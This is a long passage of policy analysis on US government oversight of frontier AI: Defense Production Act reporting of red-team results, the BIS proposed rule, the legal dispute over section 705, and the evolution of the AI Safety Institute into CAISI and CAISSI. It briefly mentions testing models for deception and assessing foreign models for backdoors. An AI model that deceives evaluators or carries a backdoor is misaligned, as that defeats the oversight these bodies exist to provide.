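Under the proposal, a company could have released a model before sending BIS the test results. Suppose a company finishes training a model in late July, tests it throughout August and releases it on September 10. If BIS takes a week to reply to the company's July 15 notice, the answers are due on August 21, while testing is still under way. The next round begins with the October 15 notice, and the company's answers are due in late November, about ten weeks after release. BIS could have shortened the gap by asking follow-up questions, but the proposal would not have required the company to delay the release.

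BIS estimated that the survey would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. If 15 companies responded, the top of BIS's range for how many were over the thresholds, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarter. The estimate makes sense only for paperwork, since recruiting novices for a laboratory study or paying a team to attack a model for weeks would take far more hours. This is further evidence that BIS was asking companies to report test results rather than ordering them to run tests.

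Commenters disagreed about how much companies should have to report. The trade group CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It also wanted companies with no new developments to be able to affirm that an activity was continuing without reporting the details again. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI. He asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-teaming, and for a confidential channel through which employees could tell the government about problems. The channel addresses a real gap, because BIS would otherwise have depended on each company's own account of its tests.

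BIS never finalized the rule. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to BIS's survey regulations, but the regulations on the agency's website end at section 702.6. A database of federal documents still listed BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule in June 2026.

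### What companies sent, and what happened to it

Three days after BIS sent the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every task with a 90-day deadline. It listed the use of the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports of safety test results, though companies had had only three days to respond to the survey. Stanford HAI's tracker, last updated in June 2024, notes that the White House considered the task "implemented" but rates it "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply.

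The main official evidence that companies answered is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), published that autumn. The department wrote that developers "have notified" it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The September proposal supports this indirectly, since it refers to companies that completed the survey and excuses them from reporting the same facts twice.

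So some companies answered, but Commerce has not published how many received the survey, how many replied, who they were, or which models they described. It has not disclosed any findings. The public record contains no refusals, subpoenas or prosecutions, which could mean that every company complied or that BIS did not press those that didn't.

The published documents do not show which models Commerce's sentence refers to. A senior official told reporters in 2023 that the threshold would not catch "any system currently on the market", as CIO Dive reported, and a year later BIS said it was above all or virtually all models in use. A company needs a trained model before it can have red-team results, so perhaps one or two models had exceeded the threshold, or companies had tested unfinished ones. BIS may also have asked about smaller models, since it chose recipients by whether they were working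 on potential dual-use models.

The silence is partly required by law. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing information that a company supplies in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS treats every survey response as confidential, and an official who willfully discloses one can go to prison for up to a year. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST for the reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had filed. The request's public page shows a reply from NIST but no company reports. BIS ran the survey, so a request to NIST was unlikely to produce them.

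Confidentiality only partly explains why Commerce did not publish more. The department could probably have released the number of questionnaires BIS sent, which companies did not supply, or a general account of how it used the answers, without revealing any company's secrets.

The largest gap in the public record is what officials did with the results. Section 4.2(a) does not require anyone to analyze the reports, compare them with independent tests, or act on bad results. BIS's proposal describes possible uses, mostly related to defense supply. The government might decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, judge which were reliable and secure enough for military products, or invest in countering a dangerous capability. No public document shows that an official did any of these things because of a survey response, or that BIS shared the responses with the AI Safety Institute,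 whose staff were best placed to judge them.

### How far the duty bound companies

The order placed obligations on the Secretary of Commerce. Companies that received the survey had to answer it, and the proposed rule would have applied to every developer and cluster owner it covered.

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Critics disputed whether that purpose covered safety tests of commercial AI, but the section explicitly allows the president to demand information from companies. This gave the duty a firmer basis than the 2023 voluntary commitments had.

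Refusal could have been a crime under Section 705, which punishes willful failure to comply with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000, and it is trivial for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run. The prison term is a more serious threat to the executives responsible. BIS would more likely have begun with a subpoena and then asked a federal court to enforce it. A company that defied the court would have been in contempt, which is not subject to the $10,000 limit.

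Commerce did part of what the order required. BIS sent the survey on time and received answers, but it never set up the ongoing reporting, and NIST never finished the guidance that was supposed to shape the tests.

In January 2025, Trump ended the instruction to collect reports, which took only a signature. A final rule would have been harder to undo. Ending the instruction did not remove BIS's power to collect the reports, because its survey authority predates the order and lasts for as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force and for two years afterward. A later administration could therefore send the same questionnaire again without a new statute.

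## The dispute over using the Defense Production Act

Commerce could compel answers to its January 2024 survey only because of section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the Act in 1950 to get American industry producing for the Korean War, and critics of Biden's order argued that a law meant to increase production did not authorize the government to require reports on AI safety. The wording of section 705 is broader than many of them acknowledged, but it justifies a single survey more clearly than the permanent quarterly reports that BIS later proposed.

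### What section 705 allows

The Act has three working parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to prioritize certain orders. Title III lets the president fund new production through loans, purchases and grants. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including those in section 705. Biden relied only on section 705 for the reporting requirement, so he was not telling any company what to build or whom to sell it to.

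Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where he judges this "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence stating that this authority includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

Lawyers can read these sentences together in two ways. On a narrow reading, the information must help the president do something else that the Act authorizes, such as subsidizing a factory. On a broader reading, studying an industry is a permitted use in itself, even if the government never buys or subsidizes anything. The 2003 sentence favors the broader reading, because officials often have to study an industry to find out whether it needs help. Even so, a study under section 705 must concern industry's ability to support the national defense.

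The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" has broadened since 1950, when it covered military and atomic energy operations. Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI* that Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

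### Industrial-base surveys before AI

BIS calls its studies industrial-base assessments. Agencies such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA request them to learn about the suppliers they depend on. According to BIS, most of the surveys cover employment, finances, suppliers, production, research and export controls. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Defense Production Act* (2025) that four departments had requested or completed assessments of sectors such as microelectronics.

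These surveys have sometimes gone beyond defense contractors and factory output. In 2011, Commerce sent telecommunications companies a mandatory survey about foreign-made equipment in their networks and about security incidents. That survey is a fairly close precedent for asking AI companies how they protect their models, but a weaker one for asking whether a product could help someone make a biological weapon, because that question concerns the product's dangers to the public rather than the industry's capacity to supply it.

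Presidents have used other parts of the Act for civilian purposes. Gerald Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Jimmy Carter used it to fund synthetic fuels. During the COVID-19 pandemic Trump used it to get ventilators made and to keep meat-processing plants open, and Biden later used it to increase the supply of baby formula. When Biden signed the AI order, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* described the Act as a power presidents had "routinely used".

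Mehra thinks the meat and baby-formula orders also exceeded the statute. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains more generally that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. These examples show that presidents have read "national defense" broadly. But they are poor guides to section 705, because most involved directing production or paying for it, which is more intrusive than asking questions.

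### Whether the reports served the national defense

Critics often began by arguing that the Defense Production Act was a law for fixing shortages, and that there was no emergency and no shortage of AI models. The government was not trying to buy the models it asked about, and companies were already building them as fast as they could. Mehra puts the AI market's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion.

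The lack of an emergency is a weak legal objection to using the Act. The Act's statement of purpose covers peacetime as well as emergencies, and section 705 requires neither a declared emergency nor a planned purchase. If the Defense Department wants to know whether American companies could supply a technology in five years, the most important companies to ask may be those that have never sold to the department.

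Mehra's more serious objection is that the order pursued the wrong purposes. The Act's power to collect information exists to help administer the Act, and Biden explained his order partly by citing discrimination, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Reports gathered for those purposes would help officials write future AI regulations rather than secure goods for the military. They might even slow American companies down and weaken the country against China.

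This argument relies heavily on the parts of the order outside section 4.2. The reporting duty itself concerned training runs, security and dangerous capabilities, and BIS defended its 2024 proposal almost entirely on military grounds. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and argued that they would need more powerful models to stay competitive. BIS concluded that officials had to know who was building such models and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. They also had to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill someone.

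BIS's argument works well for questions about computing clusters, security and reliability, but it is more strained for biological weapons. BIS wrote that the government must prepare the defense industry for the possibility that adversaries will use AI models to develop weapons, and that test results would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures. A novice who misuses a pathogen with a chatbot's help is a threat to the country, but the connection to industrial capacity is indirect.

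BIS had a more direct justification available. The statute defines national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, and a model that can break into power companies' computers plainly bears on both. BIS quoted the definition in its notice but left out the sentence about critical infrastructure. It may have thought that an argument about military equipment would be easier to defend in court than one about protecting civilians.

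Mehra's own proposals suggest that the dispute is narrower than it first appears. She accepts that section 705's "broad language" would give a president significant discretion over AI reporting if the reports served the Act's purposes. She thinks courts would probably defer to a Trump order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggests using the Act to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. That would go further than the duty Biden imposed, which probably left companies free to run no tests. She objects to the reasons Biden gave and the way he connected them to defense, and a future president could fix much of that with better drafting.

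### From a survey to a standing duty

The objection is harder to answer for the rule BIS proposed in September 2024. An ordinary survey has a list of recipients and a closing date, but under the proposal companies would have had to come forward on their own and keep reporting every quarter. A critic could fairly say that BIS was setting up permanent supervision of an industry under a power to study it.

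Supporters have a good reply in the text of section 705, which allows demands by regulation as well as by subpoena, so Congress expected some of them to take the form of rules. The power to require "the keeping of such records" also suggests obligations that last longer than one questionnaire. A technology that changes every few months is difficult to study with a single survey, and BIS called its work an "ongoing assessment".

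The proposal would not have let BIS license developers, set safety standards or delay a release. If BIS had used section 705 to forbid a company from releasing a model until it passed a test, the company would have had an excellent case against the ban, because the section authorizes the government to obtain information, not to approve products. Requiring a quarterly report is much closer to what the statute describes, though the reports would have given the government a better basis for asking Congress for stronger powers later.

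### Speech, secrets and small developers

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company forced to describe its model's dangers may have to state a judgment it does not share, and officials could use the reports to pressure companies whose models give politically unwelcome answers. Steve DelBianco, head of the technology trade group NetChoice, called the red-team reporting de facto censorship because he expected officials to look for bias and disinformation. His worry had some basis, since the order's definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, but none of the four topics on which companies initially had to report results was about bias.

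Courts have struck down some reporting requirements. In September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Those reports were public and concerned contested opinions about speech. A confidential report that a model found 12 software flaws in a test is more like the technical and financial information that companies routinely give regulators. The government's legal position would have been weaker if it had asked a company to say whether its model was "safe" without specifying a test or definition.

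Trade secrets were a more practical concern. A report on a planned training run could reveal to competitors how much computing power a company had and when it hoped to release its next model. A description of how the company protected its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. In response, the government cited the Act's confidentiality rule.

The rule's criminal penalty may deter a careless official, but it does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's computers. BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The request was sensible, but it meant that BIS had proposed the reporting duty before deciding how to protect the information. Companies would not have had to hand over their model weights, since BIS wanted only descriptions of them.

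Some opponents also feared that reporting would favor large companies with legal departments. JD Vance, then a senator, warned at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that overregulating AI early would entrench the existing technology giants. The order's high compute threshold is a strong argument against this concern for the years it applied, since only a few well-funded companies were likely to reach it.

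The order asked companies to report who possessed a model's weights, but developers that publish their weights could not list everyone who had downloaded them. A developer could presumably have answered that anyone might have them. Questions about how the developer protects the weights from theft also make little sense once the weights are public. BIS would have needed different questions for these companies, and lowering the threshold later would have affected more of them.

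### Whether Congress had spoken clearly enough

The Supreme Court has become less willing to find large powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it applied the major questions doctrine, holding that an agency claiming unusually broad power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In June 2024, about ten weeks before BIS proposed its rule, the Court also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

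Applied to AI, the objection is that the 1950 Congress could not have had AI in mind, no later Congress had voted for a federal reporting system, and lawmakers were still debating whether to create one. Roll Call reported in 2023 that two senators had proposed an agency to license AI companies. Mehra adds that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. On this view, if section 705 covers the safety testing of commercial software, a president could seemingly put any industry under permanent reporting by calling it important to defense.

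The economic objection is weak. Mehra concedes that she has no cost figures. Even at $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to $1 million for all new respondents together. The companies might also have had to improve their internal record-keeping, and officials' follow-up questions might have distracted senior researchers. Even with these burdens, it would be hard to argue that the cost would have transformed the AI industry.

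The political significance of AI gives critics a better argument, but the power to require reports is small compared with the one in *West Virginia v. EPA*, where the agency wanted to shift electricity generation away from coal. It is also unclear how far the major questions doctrine applies when Congress gives a power directly to the president. Mehra writes only that it is "not inconceivable" that courts would extend it to executive orders. Some appeals courts had already relied on it when they blocked Biden's 2021 requirement that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated, so Biden faced a real risk. But judges tend to give presidents more room on national security, and section 705 expressly leaves much to the president's discretion.

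Mehra also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about a Clinton order on federal contracting, to argue that an order needs a clear link, or "nexus", to its statute's purposes. The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is not a direct precedent for rejecting an order that lacks such a link. A judge reviewing the AI duty would probably have asked about the link anyway. The objection about purpose seems likely to have been the hardest for the government to answer, especially for the questions on biological weapons and self-replication.

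No court ruled on the dispute. A company could have refused to answer the January 2024 survey and challenged section 705 when the government tried to enforce it, but there is no public sign that any did. The proposed rule never became final, so opponents had no rule to challenge. The companies may also have seen little point in a lawsuit, since most had already promised to share safety information and answering the survey cost less than litigation.

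### Who opposed the duty and who supported it

NetChoice attacked the order on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed it, calling it a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed it the same day as a critical step forward in governing AI. Smith was praising the order as a whole, so his statement does not show whether Microsoft supported the use of section 705.

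In December 2023, Trump promised in Iowa to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Early in 2024, Republican state attorneys general led by Sean Reyes of Utah complained to the Commerce Department that Biden was centralizing control over a privately developed technology without Congress's authorization. They feared that the federal government would use this control for political ends, including censorship.

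On March 21, 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the subject, titled "White House Overreach on AI". Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that the reporting requirements could scare away would-be innovators. Adam Thierer, a witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, had argued that the order turned a law for encouraging production into one for restraining it. That sums up the critics' view well, but it leaves out the part of the law that covers gathering information.

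The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous" and a hindrance to AI innovation. It did not mention the DPA. By then opponents had combined the legal argument with broader objections to regulating AI and to what Republicans saw as the order's left-wing ideas about discrimination and disinformation. A narrower legal basis would probably not have won over many of them.

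That autumn's comments on BIS's proposal were more practical. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted a lighter reporting schedule, and Chaudhry wanted a broader duty to report, but both assumed there would be some reporting requirement. The dispute over whether to require reporting at all was mainly among politicians and policy groups.

### The Act's own expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The six-year extension passed in 2018 expired on September 30, 2025, and most of the Act lapsed until November 12. Since then, Congress has extended it for a few months at a time.

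| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law, November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense policy law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The lapse had no effect on the AI reporting duty, which Trump had ended in January 2025. It might not have stopped BIS's other surveys either, because the survey power outlasts the Act by two years. But the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705, which grants that power, among the provisions exempt from the expiry date, so a company could have argued that it did not have to answer a survey during the lapse.

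The latest extension of the Defense Production Act is one sentence in a long law. That sentence, Section 2004, changes only a date in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Members were voting mainly to keep the government open, so their votes are not evidence of their views on AI reporting.

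A longer renewal was pending in the House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to approve a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would allow presidents to use Title I's power over contracts only in a declared emergency or disaster. It would not put that condition on section 705, but it would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and bar presidents from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information.

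Republicans and Democrats on the committee voted to keep the information power and increase the penalty for defying it, after three years of complaints that Biden had misused it. Republicans had also grown more enthusiastic about a broad DPA with a Republican in the White House. Trump used the Act in 2025 and 2026 to support mining and natural gas, and the Defense Department relied on it to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. If the House bill became law in that form, a later president who wanted AI companies' test results could rely on the same wording as Biden did and would face much the same arguments.

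## Building a government testing body, from the AI Safety Institute to its successors

Officials could learn from Defense Production Act reports only what companies had chosen to test. To check models itself, the government needed people who could run tests. In November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST.

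### An institute without a statute

The executive order gave the work to Commerce and NIST and did not mention an institute, though MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, describes AISI as part of the order. Congress had not created an institute either, so Commerce had to build AISI out of NIST's existing powers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting outside organizations to help, gives an idea of these powers, citing NIST's general functions, a provision on AI standards, and a law that lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with outsiders.

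None of these laws lets NIST demand a model from a company or delay a release, so AISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. This weakness probably also had a benefit, since a company has less to fear from showing unfinished work to a measurement laboratory than to a regulator that can punish it.

Because no statute established AISI, it also depended on NIST's yearly budget, which Congress can raise or cut without deciding what the institute is for. No law set the director's qualifications or term, and the Senate did not have to confirm the appointment. A Commerce Secretary could rename the institute or change its mission by issuing a press release.

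When Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, AISI lost the tasks the order had assigned it but could continue operating under NIST's own statutes, which were still in force.

MeriTalk reported in late 2024 that Congress was working to write the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into law. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called formal authorization the minimum. A statute could have fixed AISI's mission and required it to publish its findings, but Congress would still have had to approve its funding each year.

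Commerce named the institute's leaders in February 2024 and published the institute's strategy in May. By June, slides from its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a team drawn from AI companies, universities and government, with offices in San Francisco and Washington. NIST published the slides with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024).

AISI was one part of NIST's work on AI. In *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024), Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, placed it beside the AI Innovation Lab, which handled broader research and standards, and a program that applied AI to NIST's own measurement work. She credited AISI and the lab jointly with five products under the 2023 order, including Dioptra, free software for testing how models respond to attacks, and the draft guidance on misuse.

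These products were mostly documents and tools for others to use, and the institute's own testing started more slowly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a comparison published that October, still listed the American institute's evaluation work as planned, although AISI had announced its first agreements with developers in August.

### The consortium

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium to get outside help. An organization applied by sending a letter describing the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or models it could contribute. NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It asked each successful applicant to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share research. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment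 and facilities under a CRADA, but it can't pay the partner. Organizations that could not legally sign one, such as some public bodies, could join under a different agreement.

More than 600 organizations sent letters between November 2, 2023, and January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium had over 200 members when it opened on February 8, 2024, more than 280 by June, and more than 290 by December.

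The founding members listed in NIST (2024) include Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America, an institute of the AFL-CIO labor federation, and Apollo Research, a small group that tests models for deception. This broad membership was useful for collecting opinions on draft standards but less suited to testing an unreleased model, since few developers would want to show one to 280 other organizations, some of them competitors.

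The consortium had five working groups:

- risk management for generative AI
- synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI
- capability evaluations
- red-teaming
- safety and security

Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. They presented a voluntary template for reporting how an organization manages AI risks, lessons about testing models for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models against deliberate misuse. The chemical and biological work covered measuring a model's capabilities, describing the threat, and designing the test.

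NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* does not attribute these results to specific working groups. The chemical and biological lessons fit the capability-evaluation group best, and the red-teaming group may have contributed to the assessment of safeguards. After ten months, members were presenting "key takeaways" and "next steps" but had no finished test to run on a model. NIST had already published its best-known testing guidance, the July 2024 draft on misuse, but it credits a different body, its Generative AI Public Working Group, with supporting that work.

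NIST had expected to take new members in 2025, but in June of that year its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) still stated that it was not accepting new letters. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the title, and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreements. In July, NIST predicted in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that not much had happened for some time.

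The new consortium has six task groups, which work on draft testing standards, data labeling for risk assessment, evaluation methods, the flaws of language models used in intelligence analysis, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. NIST describes only the last as a restart of an earlier group. No group has red-teaming in its name, though the intelligence analysis group covers models' "susceptibility to attack".

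In 2023, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The amended agreement allows members to make only one approved statement about their participation. They can share NIST's announcements, but must send draft opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Some control is reasonable, because a company could otherwise present its membership as a government endorsement of its product. But a rule this broad could also discourage members from publicly criticizing the consortium's work, which is awkward for a body meant to find out which tests work.

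### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, he complained that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise of national security". AISI, however, had no power to regulate anyone.

The table compares the plan Kelly presented in June 2024 with the center's later mission. NIST has since changed "AI" to "SI" in the mission text.

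| Subject | AISI, 2024 | CAISI, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and get people to use it | Be industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Testing | Test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security | Lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security |
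| Developers | Give them feedback on their models | Make voluntary agreements with them, and with outside evaluators |
| Guidance | Testing, safety and security measures, and detecting synthetic content | Measuring and improving security, and helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Research | How models work internally, new ways to reduce risk, and support for independent evaluators | "Collaborative research" with industry, on no stated topics |
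| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Assess rivals' systems, including for backdoors and covert influence |
| Other countries | Share guidance and align tests with other safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and seek US dominance of standards |

Testing barely changed when AISI became CAISI. AISI had already planned to start with national security, and CAISI still relied on companies to cooperate. FedScoop judged the center's main role to be "more or less the same", which is a fair description of its testing work.

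The research plans changed more. Kelly's plan included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might eventually reveal something hidden in a model that ordinary tests miss. The later mission does not rule out such work, but small offices tend to drop work that nobody has asked them to do. Kelly's plan also promised to build up independent research and evaluation, while the later mission mentions outside evaluators only as possible partners in agreements.

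Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified the international role as new. Kelly had also wanted to help American companies operate abroad, but by getting allied governments to agree on common approaches. CAISI instead had to argue against foreign rules while testing the products those rules might cover. A finding that an American model was dangerous could help a foreign regulator argue for those rules, and the mission does not specify what the center should do in that case.

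By March 2026, the split between CAISI and the rest of NIST was fairly clear. Slides by NIST (2026) describe CAISI's testing work as agreements for access to models before release and targeted tests, conducted with other agencies, of cyber, chemical and biological risks. These tasks were similar to AISI's in 2024.

### The "super intelligence" order

The center's next name came from a change in government terminology. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" received about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. On September 29, he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

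The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the term "artificial intelligence" remains in existing laws. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new phrase the government's "preferred term".

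Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law already defined as AI, including quite modest software. The term "SI system" in a federal document therefore doesn't indicate how capable the system is. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

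In *Super Intelligence*, the Department of Commerce announced that it was updating its communications "as directed". By October 12, CAISI had become CAISSI. The renaming gave it no new power over companies, and its November web page still listed an assessment under the old name.

### Money, staff and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That puts the British institute's budget at around $80 million. CAISI has the smaller budget even though most of the leading Western developers are American.

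If each employee costs roughly $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the center's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratory studies. At the same cost per person, the British budget would pay for 320. The American team could be larger if other agencies lend it staff, and those agencies also run tests with their own money. Even so, the Associated Press's description of the center as "tiny" seems right.

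The center has also had trouble keeping people. In February 2025, the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government, most of them in their first year or two on the job. AISI was little more than a year old, so nearly everyone it had hired from outside the government may have been at risk. News reports that month put the planned dismissals at NIST at about 500 but did not establish how many would be at AISI. Kelly left the same month.

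The center's leadership was even less stable in 2026. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. As of November 8, the center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also doing the job.

This turnover matters a lot because the center depends on voluntary access. A developer has to trust the center with an unreleased model and details of the model's weaknesses, and that trust depends partly on who runs the center. A new director may have to rebuild it with each company, and an acting director who also runs NIST has less time to do so.

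OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is some evidence that OpenAI finds the tests useful, or at least prefers the center to a likely alternative, such as a regulator with the power to block releases.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration was making decisions about AI.

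The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told it that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, and in both the White House was taking a more direct role in running the center.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or play down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, because there may be no document showing who can edit a report or stop its release. By August, the center had already stopped publishing its assessments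 of models.

CAISSI never had much formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of Commerce. Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, already had authority over it and had rewritten its mission himself. The center relied mostly on custom and on NIST's reputation for careful measurement to protect its findings. Moving its leaders to the White House would give them less of that protection.

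NIST's AI testing has reportedly faced political pressure before. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a separate NIST red-teaming exercise whose report was never published. One participant suspected that officials disliked the exercise's connection with diversity policy. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. These anonymous accounts of motives are weak evidence about why the report stayed unpublished, but they suggest that keeping the center in Commerce would not have guaranteed its independence.

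Others see an advantage in the move, because being close to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also help warnings about dangerous models arrive in time, since they are of little use if they take weeks to reach someone who can act on them. A White House official could call a meeting with the NSA or the Defense Department, whose attention a small office several levels down in Commerce might struggle to get.

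The center could be both fast and independent if its leaders briefed the White House directly and its scientists kept the right to publish their results unaltered, except for classified or commercially secret details. Nothing made public by early November guaranteed that right.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers and to his new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had announced the force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The center also had another senior official to work with, because Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had become Trump's "AI czar" in October. His job was to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United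 States ahead in the technology.

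## Dividing the tests among agencies: the 2024 memorandum and its 2026 replacement

AISI's staff could test models for many dangers, but other agencies held the government's secrets about nuclear weapons and cyber operations. On October 24, 2024, Biden divided the testing among the agencies in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which his 2023 order had called for. Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which deals mainly with the AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves.

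### Who had to test what

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, divides the work among agencies. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in it. Section 3.3 contains those on testing.

Biden made AISI the main point of contact for companies on voluntary testing before and after a model's release. AISI would lead unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. Where appropriate, voluntary tests would also cover harms to civil rights, such as discrimination.

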